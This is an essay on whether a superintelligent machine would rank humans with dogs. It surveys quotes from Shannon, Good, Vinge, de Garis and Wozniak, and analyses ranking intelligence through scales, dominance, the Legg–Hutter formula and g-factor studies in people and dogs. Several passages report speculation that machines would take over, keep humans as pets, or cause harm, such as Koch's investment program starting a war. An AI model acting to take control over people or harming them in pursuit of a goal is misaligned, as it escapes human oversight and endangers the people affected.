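# Whether a superintelligent machine would rank humans with dogs, and what ranking intelligence assumes

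## The comparison with dogs and the steps it takes for granted

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence sometimes claim that humans will one day be to machines what dogs are now to humans. They mean superintelligent machines, which would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. The claim ranks three very different kinds of mind, and most people who repeat it also draw a conclusion about how the highest-ranked mind would treat the other two.

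The best-known form of the comparison comes from Claude Shannon (1916–2001), the American mathematician who founded information theory, the study of how to measure messages and send them reliably. He made it in an interview with Anthony Liversidge, *Profile of Claude Shannon*, which the magazine *Omni* ran in a slightly different form in August 1987. Liversidge asked whether Shannon could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". He made the comparison in one sentence and gave no argument for it. Liversidge then asked about a robot President of the United States, and neither man returned to the dogs.

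Many readers know a version of the quotation that Shannon probably never said. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* follows the dog sentence directly with "I'm rooting for the machines". Shannon did say he was rooting for machines, but earlier in the conversation, when Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him. Wikiquote's *Claude Elwood Shannon* gives what appears to be the magazine's own wording, which is livelier in places, and it also keeps the two answers separate. Jim Fehlinger's mailing-list post *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine* had already put the two sentences together on 1 March 2001, five days after Shannon's death.

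Read together, the words sound as if Shannon was supporting machines that would keep humans as humans keep dogs. That isn't wholly out of character. Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2024) quotes a passage from Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography in which he looks forward to a "phase-out" of the "stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race" in favour of the computer. The biographers add that he was only half joking.

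Shannon was calmer when the journalist John Horgan interviewed him on 2 November 1989. In Horgan's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he found it plausible that "in a few decades machines will be beyond humans". Asked whether he worried about machines taking over some human functions, he replied that "so long as we build them, they won't take over". He saw no conflict between machines surpassing people and people remaining in control.

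### Other versions of the comparison

Shannon's condition was that people go on building the machines. The British statistician I. J. Good had dropped that condition more than twenty years earlier. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

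Good's definition doesn't mention animals. He wanted to show that the project was worth an enormous sum, and he estimated its value, with some humour, in units of the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world. He admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant. He left open how the machines would behave towards people, though he guessed that people would fear, respect and perhaps love the machines.

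The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added the comparison with animals in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted Good's definition and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, Vinge wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". This comparison is about control. Later in the essay, he conveyed how bad a world after the arrival of such machines could be by asking readers to think of the different ways in which people relate to animals. By 1998 the comparison was familiar enough for Hal Finney to open a debate about it on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In the first of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, he called it "an attractive analogy", under a subject line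 about whether posthumans would be understandable.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, cared mostly about the size of the gap between humans and machines. In *The Artilect War*, he describes machines he calls artilects, with mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times above the human level", and he has written elsewhere that people would look to them as mice look to us. He needed a gap that large to support his political forecast that humanity would split bitterly over whether to build artilects at all. He was open about his own sympathies, and Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* quotes him telling the *New York Times Magazine* in August 1999 that humans "should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution".

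Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, drew opposite lessons from the comparison with pets within a few months. In March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that computers would take over from humans, "no question", and wondered whether people would end up as gods, as family pets or as "ants that get stepped on". Laura Entis reported this as a warning in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*. By June he still expected robots to be smarter than people and in charge, but he now thought they would choose to keep humans around as part of nature, much as families keep dogs, according to The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*. Fortune (2015) reported that he found the thought comforting. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* records that he had begun to feed his own dog fillet steak, on the principle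 of "do unto others".

The steak has a precedent in Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. Vinge liked the rule, but he said that most of his friends did not believe it and conceded that it was hard to say what a superior would gain by following it.

### Three readings of one sentence

All of these writers use the word "intelligence", but few define it. The neuroscientist Christof Koch thought this omission embarrassing for the whole field. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that "we don't understand what we mean by 'intelligence'". A provisional definition is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. A chess program scores low on this definition however well it plays, because it has one goal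 and one environment. A dog scores much higher, because it can find food, read other dogs and find its way home through a wood or a town. The definition leaves out how to weigh one goal against another, which goals a mind has, and whether there is anything it feels like to be that mind.

The definition of superintelligence given at the outset is a little looser than Good's definition of ultraintelligence, which requires the machine to outdo humans at *all* intellectual activities. Both definitions compare the machine only with humans, and neither gives a unit for measuring how far ahead it is. The comparison with dogs could therefore mean at least three things.

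Humans are more intelligent than dogs on the provisional definition, because they pursue a far wider range of goals in far more kinds of places. This rules out the literal reading of the comparison, that the two are equally intelligent and people fail to notice because they are vain or too close to see it. A machine that rated them as equal would be mistaken.

**Proportion.** Shannon's words have the form "A is to B as C is to D", so they most naturally mean that the machine exceeds humans by as much as humans exceed dogs.

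A superintelligent machine could treat humans and dogs alike out of indifference. It can tell them apart, but the difference has no bearing on its goals. Similarly, a contractor clearing a wood for a road may know which trees are oaks and which are hawthorns, but he bulldozes both.

Equality and proportion exclude each other, though people easily confuse them. Suppose intelligence lies on a single line, with the dog at *d*, the human at *h* and the machine at *m*. Equality means *h* = *d*. Proportion, if it compares differences, means *m* − *h* = *h* − *d*. Together they imply that *m* = *h*, so the machine is no cleverer than a person. Shannon's sentence is forceful because the gap between people and dogs is large. If that gap were smaller, the machine's lead over people would be smaller too.

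Proportion doesn't by itself make humans and dogs look alike, either. If the machine exceeds the human by as much as the human exceeds the dog, the human is exactly halfway between them, and the machine is twice as far from the dog as it is from us. But if a human scores 1,000 times what a dog scores and a machine scores 1,000 times what a human scores, the human has 0.1% of the machine's score and the dog has 0.0001%, and both could seem negligible next to the machine. Whether the dog comparison suggests that a machine would lump us with dogs therefore depends on whether "as" compares differences or ratios, and on whether intelligence comes in amounts that allow either comparison. Shannon did not say, and he had no reason to in an answer about friendly robots.

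Indifference requires none of this arithmetic. It is a claim about what the machine wants.

### Estimate and treatment

The question of how a superintelligence would "regard" us covers both its estimate of our intelligence and its treatment of us. In ordinary speech, people don't separate the two, as when an employee complains that his manager regards him as a child.

Wozniak's change of mind shows that ranking robots above people doesn't settle how they would treat us. He ranked robots higher in both March and June 2015, but he went from expecting them to step on people to expecting them to feed people steak. TechRadar's article on Shannon contains the same split. Its headline presents his quotation as a warning about superintelligent AI, while the text finds companionship and "mutual love and respect" in it. Shannon's sentence can't settle which reading is right, because it estimates where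 humans will rank without saying how they will be treated. Readers fill in the treatment from what they think it is like to be a dog.

Dogs are an awkward comparison because people treat them in so many different ways. Some dogs sleep on their owners' beds, while others guard scrapyards or live in laboratories. How intelligent their owners think dogs are explains little of this variation.

### Four premises

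Set out in full, the argument that usually lies behind the comparison goes like this:

1. Dogs, humans and machines all have a place on one line from less to more intelligent.
2. A machine could stand far above humans on that line, at a distance that dwarfs the gap between humans and dogs.
3. A judge that far above would see humans and dogs as alike in intelligence.
4. The judge's treatment of humans would follow from that estimate.

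If all four premises hold, a superintelligence would treat humans about as it treats dogs. That doesn't establish either of Wozniak's outcomes, in which humans become pets or get stepped on like ants. Both also require the machine to treat lesser creatures as people do, and nothing in the four premises supports that assumption.

Each premise can be false without the rest of the comparison failing. One premise is that intelligence can be ranked on a single line. Good noticed that in his day a chess player and a computer made a strong team, because the machine was faster and more accurate at routine calculation and the human had more imagination. Neither was simply above the other. He also passed on an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. Ranking intelligence by one number leads to results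 like this. If no single line exists, "far above" loses its strict sense. But a machine might still beat people by a wide margin at virtually every cognitive task. It might also still class humans and dogs together, say as slow animals that cannot copy themselves, and treat both accordingly.

Even if intelligence lies on one line, and a machine high enough on it would lump us with dogs and act on that, perhaps nobody will ever build one. Vinge allowed for this. He wrote that if single neurons compute much more than most researchers then believed, hardware might stop improving before machines ever "wake up". Koch saw "no discernible principle" that would prevent an AI more intelligent than any person alive. That seems right, but the argument needs a much stronger claim, because a machine somewhat cleverer than the cleverest person would not be ahead of us by far more than we are ahead of dogs.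 Good's intelligence explosion is supposed to cover the remaining distance. He called the explosion unquestionable but did not show that each round of redesign would gain as much as the one before.

However far the machine is above us in intelligence, and even if it treats creatures according to their intelligence, it might still easily tell humans from dogs. A chess grandmaster beats both beginners and decent club players every time, but can tell them apart within a few moves. A machine that could do the same would place both humans and dogs far below itself and still treat them differently.

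The last step in the comparison is from how the machine ranks us to how it treats us, and this step can fail even if the machine does think of us as dogs. Koch took from Bostrom's book the point that the danger of such a machine depends on its ultimate goals, not on how smart it is. This is close to what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine that ranked humans with dogs could still take excellent care of us if it wanted such creatures to flourish. A machine can also do people great harm without forming any estimate of their intelligence. Koch's example is a narrow program whose only task is to maximise returns on investment, and which sets off a war because it has hedged the right stocks.

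## Whether different minds can be put in one order

The first premise is that every mind has a place on one line. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), and they point out that forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on it. These forecasts plot intelligence against time, and if minds have no linear order, the vertical axis measures nothing.

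### What a ranking needs

A ranking of minds requires any two to be comparable, meaning that either one is more intelligent than the other or they tie. The ranking must also be transitive, so if the machine ranks above the human and the human above the dog, the machine must rank above the dog.

These conditions give only an order. Numbers that carry only an order form an ordinal scale, such as Mohs's scale of mineral hardness. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, because corundum scratches topaz and diamond scratches both. If geologists changed diamond's number to 50, the scale would hold the same information. So we can't tell from the numbers whether diamond is as far above corundum as corundum is above topaz.

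An interval scale has equal units. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. The claim that a machine exceeds humans by as much as humans exceed dogs requires at least an interval scale. The claim that it is a thousand times more intelligent also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

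Some researchers deny that different minds can be compared in intelligence at all. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, place AI researchers on a spectrum from realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity that scientists could measure in any system, to pluralists, who think there are many capacities with no common measure. A pluralist might point to the desert ant, which finds its way home over featureless ground by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled. That method would fail in a forest, where animals do better with landmarks. In the pluralist's view, the ant and the forest animal are using different capacities, so ranking them is a category error.

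Oldenburg and colleagues also describe a drawback of this view. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word is no longer informative. Realists need not believe that all minds fit into a single order. They hold that there is a best way of turning computing resources into results, but different systems could be best under different limits.

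Pluralism seems too strong for the question about dogs. A dog and a human can look for the same lost glove, and one of them will find it sooner. They may use quite different methods, and the dog may not know that it is a glove, but we can still compare their results. It is harder to combine the results of several tasks into one overall ranking.

### Three tasks and six orders

Suppose someone tests a dog, a human and a machine on three tasks: tracking a scent, doing mathematics, and fetching an object in an unfamiliar house. The scores below are invented, and each is out of 10. The last three columns give the totals under three sets of weights, with each set listing the weights for scent, mathematics and fetching in that order.

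| | Scent | Mathematics | Fetching | Equal weights | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9 | 0 | 6 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Human | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Machine | 0 | 10 | 3 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 1.9 |

With equal weights the order is human, dog, machine. From the same marks, someone who cares mostly about mathematics gets machine, human, dog, and someone who cares mostly about scent gets dog, human, machine. The right weights will produce any of the six possible orders. For instance, if the tester drops fetching and weighs the other two tasks equally, the machine has 5, the dog 4.5 and the human 4.

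The tester might try to avoid weights by counting who wins more tasks in each pair. On these scores that works, and the human comes first. But if an electronic nose raised the machine's scent score from 0 to 5, the method would no longer give an order, because the machine would beat the human at scent and mathematics, the human would beat the dog at mathematics and fetching, and the dog would beat the machine at scent and fetching.

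Weighted totals can't produce a circular ranking like this, because they are ordinary numbers. But they depend on the units used within each task. Suppose a different examiner marks the scent test and gives the dog 10 and the human 1, instead of 9 and 2. The dog still beats the human on that test, but with equal weights the three marks now add up to 16 for the dog and 15 for the human, putting the dog first. So even if we only want to rank minds, using totals requires more than their order on each task.

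A second machine that scores 10 on everything comes first under any weights, but the size of its lead depends entirely on the weights. With equal weights, its lead over the human is 14 times the human's lead over the dog (4.67 points against 0.33). With the mathematics-heavy weights, the two leads are about equal (4.2 and 4.3 points), as Shannon's sentence requires. With the scent-heavy weights, the human is 3 points behind the dog, so there is no human lead to compare with. The tester can make the ratio of the machine's lead to the human's as large as he likes by moving the weights towards the point where the human and dog tie.

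Ratios don't help, because the weights also determine which ratio is larger. With equal weights, the second machine has 1.9 times the human's score and the human has 1.07 times the dog's. With the mathematics-heavy weights, the figures are 1.7 and 3.9, so the gap between human and dog is larger than the gap between machine and human.

Researchers do choose weights like these. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how close an AI system comes to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The measure covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, and each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

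In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on processing speed and nothing on long-term memory storage earns nine points across the two abilities, as does a system with 90% on knowledge and nothing on speed. Reynolds thinks these failures are very different, because a system that retains nothing new from one session to the next lacks something essential to general intelligence.

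The scores can also be combined in different ways. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reworks the same results using methods that include a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A single zero would make the result zero, so the method replaces zeros with one millionth. Applied to the ten published ability scores, this gives GPT-5 about 15% and GPT-4 about 0.2%. GPT-5's score is about 66 times GPT-4's by this method, compared with about twice in the original results. Replacing zeros with one thousandth instead makes it about eight times GPT-4's.

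GPT-5 comes out ahead every time because it scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. This relation is called dominance. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on some. The machine with straight tens dominates both the human and the dog. Neither the human nor the dog dominates the other, because the dog is better at the scent test and the human is better at other tasks.

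### A score over every possible environment

The ten abilities come from the study of human beings, which makes them a poor basis for ranking dogs. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this kind of bias by including every task that a computer could set. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the provisional definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and turned it into a formula:

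Υ(π) = Σ over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. An environment, μ, takes the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

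V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total never exceeds 1, so that no single environment can outweigh the rest. The sum includes every such environment that a computer could simulate.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An agent that follows this principle should do well on average.

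The measure gives sensible results for simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. The human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wonder whether it would score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general.

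They count the measure's single scale for all agents as a merit. For a fixed definition of K, the measure does provide such a scale, and its units are equal because each is an amount of expected reward. But the scale depends on how K is defined.

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess could describe chess in a few bits. The formal theory uses a reference machine in place of a language. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because a fixed translation program lets one machine run another's programs, so K changes by no more than the length of the translator. But K is in the exponent of the formula, so switching to a machine that needs a 100-bit translator could multiply some weights by up to about 10^30 and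 leave others unchanged. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple.

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It uses an environment in which the first action fixes all later rewards. Suppose that pressing the left button brings a reward of 1 forever and pressing the right button brings 0 forever, outcomes that Leike and Hutter call heaven and hell. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight and all the others share the remaining 0.1%, every agent that starts with the left button scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the right button scores below 0.001, however cleverly it would act afterwards.

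The same trick works against AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original weights. Leike and Hutter work out AIXI's first action and choose weights that favor environments where that action ends all future reward, which puts AIXI close to the bottom. They also prove that suitable weights can bring any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, as close to the top as one likes. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

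These cases are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that such reference machines should count as unnatural. Perhaps all the natural ones would give the same result for dogs and humans, but nobody has managed to define what makes a reference machine natural. Markus Müller looked for a stable average over machines that simulate one another and found that none exists. Someone could instead require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but the result would then depend on the choice of standard. The formula is still less arbitrary than the table of three tasks, because a simple reference machine at least wouldn't have been picked to favor dogs or people. But it can't be used to measure how far apart two minds are until someone picks a reference machine.

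### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the popular case against the linear model in an April 2017 essay. He wrote that intelligence is not a single dimension, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept". He complained that technical people draw intelligence as if it were loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius higher up and a machine far above both.

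He compares this picture to the old ladder of nature, with fish on a low rung and humans at the top. Every species alive today comes from three billion years of successful reproduction, so he thinks none is more evolved than another. This is a weak argument about intelligence, because lineages of the same age can differ enormously in any particular ability. He makes a better argument when he challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, because nobody has a measurement that would do it. He says a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, while its other abilities are weak compared with ours.

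Kelly also predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineers always have to trade one quality against another. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The prediction may well be right, but it is hard to reconcile with his first claim, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. An entity that did everything better than we do would be smarter than us in a clear sense, even if no such entity is ever built.

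Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version. They imagine someone sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting each type and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for hopeless performance at something important. One such model, Model X, might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different number. The three columns of totals in the table above are a small example.

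They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and they call it "massively multidimensional". We seem general to ourselves partly because we test ourselves where we do well. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Calling a language model stupid after leaving its server in the desert without power would be like a dolphin blaming us for how we perform in the sea.

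They call what AI has "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't expect. Familiar intelligence resembles ours. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's in most respects, and an AI system's is stranger than either. A machine could also put humans and dogs in the same class because both are strange to it in similar ways, without ranking them.

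Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep an advantage at some tasks as long as machines have a different architecture from ours. That doesn't follow from the rest of their argument, because a machine could surpass us on every dimension of intelligence even if there were thousands.

The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on another. This might seem to rule out putting different minds in one order, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel relies on the theorems in an essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that first appeared in July 2017. Suppose someone has to guess the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. After 0000, half of all possible sequences continue with 0 and half with 1. Averaged over every possible sequence, a person who spots patterns is therefore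 right exactly as often as a person who tosses a coin.

The theorem doesn't count against superintelligence in particular, because a human, a dog and the coin all tie in that average. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective commented that, despite the theorems, humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The average gives every possible problem equal weight, however unlikely anyone is to meet it. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the tie because it gives more weight to simple environments. Equal weighting is itself an extreme choice, so the theorem isn't neutral about weights either.

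Hoel concedes that the theorem ignores how likely each problem is, so he relies instead on a looser principle that he thinks also holds in evolution and engineering. He imagines an organism fitter in every environment than whatever now lives there. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says people can define such a creature but nobody could build it, and that the same is true of a superintelligence.

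That comparison sets too high a standard, because Hoel's organism has to beat the champion of every niche, whereas a superintelligence only has to beat humans. Trade-offs limit a design when it is already close to the best possible, and the same commenter doubted that humans are anywhere near that point. He compared this to speed: nothing can go faster than light, but a machine can be much slower than light and still far faster than a person. A machine can also avoid some trade-offs by keeping many specialised parts and switching between them. Hoel has since added in The Intrinsic Perspective that single AI systems now do well at several tasks without the switching he had described. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

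### Better at everything

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He argued that although intelligence may have many dimensions, one mind can still be more intelligent than another "by being superior in every dimension". He gave an example from baseball, where a centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit hard. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and is therefore a far better centre fielder.

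This is dominance, and it also answers the case of Model X and Model Y. Two plausible models can rank minds differently when each mind has its own strengths, but they will give the same order when one mind is better at everything, as long as a better score on a task never lowers the total. Dominance needs only an order on each task, so the units don't have to be equal. If the second examiner re-marks the scent test, or marks it on a scale of 1 to 1,000, the machine with straight tens still has the top mark.

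Chilson and Schwitzgebel use a similar idea. They grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", without choosing one. The choice can be arbitrary if every reasonable metric gives the same answer.

A reader of Princeton CITP replied that we more or less know what the skills of a centre fielder are, and asked whether we understand intelligence as well. This is a serious objection, and a proof by Leike and Hutter strengthens it. If two agents behave alike up to some moment and then differ, there is an environment that leads up to exactly that moment and then rewards the first agent for ever and the second not at all. There is also an environment that does the reverse. So if the list of tasks includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other, and even AIXI doesn't dominate an agent that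 does nothing.

Dominance therefore needs a shorter list of tasks. The usual definition of superintelligence provides one by including only cognitive domains "of interest". This excludes, for example, an environment that rewards only agents that press the left button on their fortieth move. Somebody still has to decide which tasks are of interest, and dogs would choose differently from us. But this is a much smaller decision than choosing weights, because it doesn't require deciding how much each task counts.

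The definition also covers only "virtually all" domains. Suppose a machine scores 10 at mathematics and fetching but only 1 at scent tracking, where the human scores 2. The machine doesn't dominate the human, but the human ranks higher only if scent tracking carries more than two-thirds of the total weight, and few people would accept that as a measure of intelligence. A few such exceptions make the order depend slightly on the weights but don't put it in serious doubt.

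Such a machine may never exist. Felten expected people to live "for quite a while" with machines that are better at some things and worse at others. He thought that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines would overtake us gradually, in more and more dimensions. During that period, which includes today's uneven models, the question of whether machines are more intelligent than humans has no definite answer, and Kelly is right about it.

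Even complete dominance doesn't establish how far apart two minds are. The machine with straight tens beats the human by 8 points at scent, 4 at mathematics and 2 at fetching. The human beats the dog by 6 at mathematics and 2 at fetching, and loses by 7 at scent. Saying that the machine is as far above us as we are above dogs requires turning each set of three differences into a single gap, which takes weights and equal units. The criticism of the single scale defeats this premise, but not the more modest claim that a machine could be above us.

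If the machine's lead over us were larger than our lead over dogs on every task, it would be further above us than we are above dogs, whatever weights we chose. A machine that scores 10 on every task doesn't meet this condition, because at mathematics it leads us by 4 and we lead the dog by 6. This is partly because the test stops at 10. The machine might have a larger lead on a harder test, but the size of that lead would depend on who sets the questions.

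Humans aren't better than dogs at everything. Dogs have a better sense of smell, which is why customs officers use them. A machine that was better than humans at everything would therefore be above us in a way that we aren't above dogs, unless we leave scent off the list of abilities.

Weights would be less arbitrary if a single ability explained performance on many tasks, since each task could then be weighted by how much it depends on that ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a real, measurable general intelligence would partly solve the problem, but they doubt that one exists. The best-known candidate is the general factor that psychologists extract from human test scores, which describes differences within one species.

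## What tests of people, dogs and AI models show about general intelligence

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He attributed this to a single general intelligence, which he labelled *g*. If every kind of mind had some *g*, researchers could use it to weight different abilities when ranking the dog, the human and the machine.

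### From a table of correlations to one factor

The analysis starts from correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (always together). Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation (picturing how a shape would look from another side), and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

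| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rotation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold and find in almost every set of mental tests they give to people. They then rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1, which gives the three tests a total variance of 3. Principal component analysis finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the tests with the largest variance when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here the best weights are equal, and the first component has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, or two-thirds of the total.

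The first component's share of the variance means less when there are few tests. With three uncorrelated tests, the first component would still account for a third of the variance, compared with a twelfth for twelve such tests. Factor analysis, a related method, excludes variance specific to each test, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

In people, scores on tests of different abilities correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, according to figures collected in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the general factor's share of the variance at 40 to 60%. It also reports that general factors from quite different sets of tests correlate with one another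 above 0.95, so the result hardly depends on which human test battery a psychologist uses.

Psychologists agree about the correlations much more than about their cause. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen, a later defender of *g*, as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that neither was needed to explain the correlations. If the mind has 100 independent, equally important processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25 processes and correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. This reproduces the table above without any general ability.

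Two newer theories also explain test scores without a single general capacity. In mutualism, abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn arithmetic from a book. In process overlap theory, many different tests require the same few processes, such as keeping attention on the task. Krakauer notes that in these theories and Thomson's, *g* summarizes test scores but is not a single capacity that produces them.

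Whatever its cause, *g* describes differences between people. An ability that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to the variance, so it can't contribute to *g*. Nearly every adult can follow a story and open a door with a key, so these abilities contribute very little to *g*, even though they are a large part of what separates people from dogs.

### Border collies and other dogs

Dogs differ from one another too. Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, tested 68 border collies on getting round a barrier in four layouts, following a person's pointing, and telling a larger quantity from a smaller one. Dogs that got round the barriers quickly also tended to choose well in the other tasks. The best-fitting model had three narrow factors, for detour time, choice time and choice score, with a general factor above them. Together the four factors accounted for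 68% of the variance, but the general factor alone for only 17%.

Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, point out that three tasks and one breed provide limited evidence. They tested 129 dogs, including 33 breeds and many mixed-breed dogs, on seven cognitive tasks. They dropped the pointing task because a dog's score changed too much between sessions. The five measures they kept fell into two groups. The problem-solving group covered persisting with a food toy, getting food out of a box and remembering where food was hidden. The other group covered learning what earns a reward. The two groups correlated at 0.47, and a model with a general factor above both fitted better than the models without one. The first factor accounted for 30% of the variance, or 28% after adjusting for the dogs' ages.

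This factor may not reflect intelligence alone. Bognár and colleagues found that it was moderately related to how actively a dog explored a room and how much it preferred new objects. A lively, curious dog gets more done in a 45-second trial, however well it reasons. Still, two separate teams have found something like a general factor in dogs, so it seems reasonable to say that some dogs are cleverer than others across several tasks.

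Ranking dogs against each other does not show how they compare with other species. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) reviews how dogs compare with other animals in three overlapping groups they belong to: carnivorans (the order of mammals that includes cats, bears and hyenas), animals that hunt in groups, and domestic animals. Lea and Osthaus compared the species one domain at a time and declined to rank them in a single order.

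A dog's sense of smell is excellent, but some other carnivorans and domestic animals have similar abilities. Dogs navigate well, though homing pigeons do far better. Dogs are not especially good at physical problems, and spotted hyenas seem to do better at some of them. Dogs do best at social tasks, and are very good at using a person's behaviour as a cue, better than chimpanzees. However, chimpanzees and dolphins will inspect a mark on their own bodies when they see it in a mirror, and Lea and Osthaus knew of no evidence that dogs do the same. So chimpanzees don't do better than dogs on every test, even though most people would call chimpanzees more intelligent.

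Lea and Osthaus conclude that dog cognition is about what one would expect from an animal that is a carnivoran, a social hunter and domesticated. They warn that the evidence is uneven, because researchers have tested dogs far more than any other carnivoran and have rarely used the same procedure on different species. Cats or hyenas may seem to lack some abilities only because nobody has tested for them.

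### Why a factor within one group doesn't rank another

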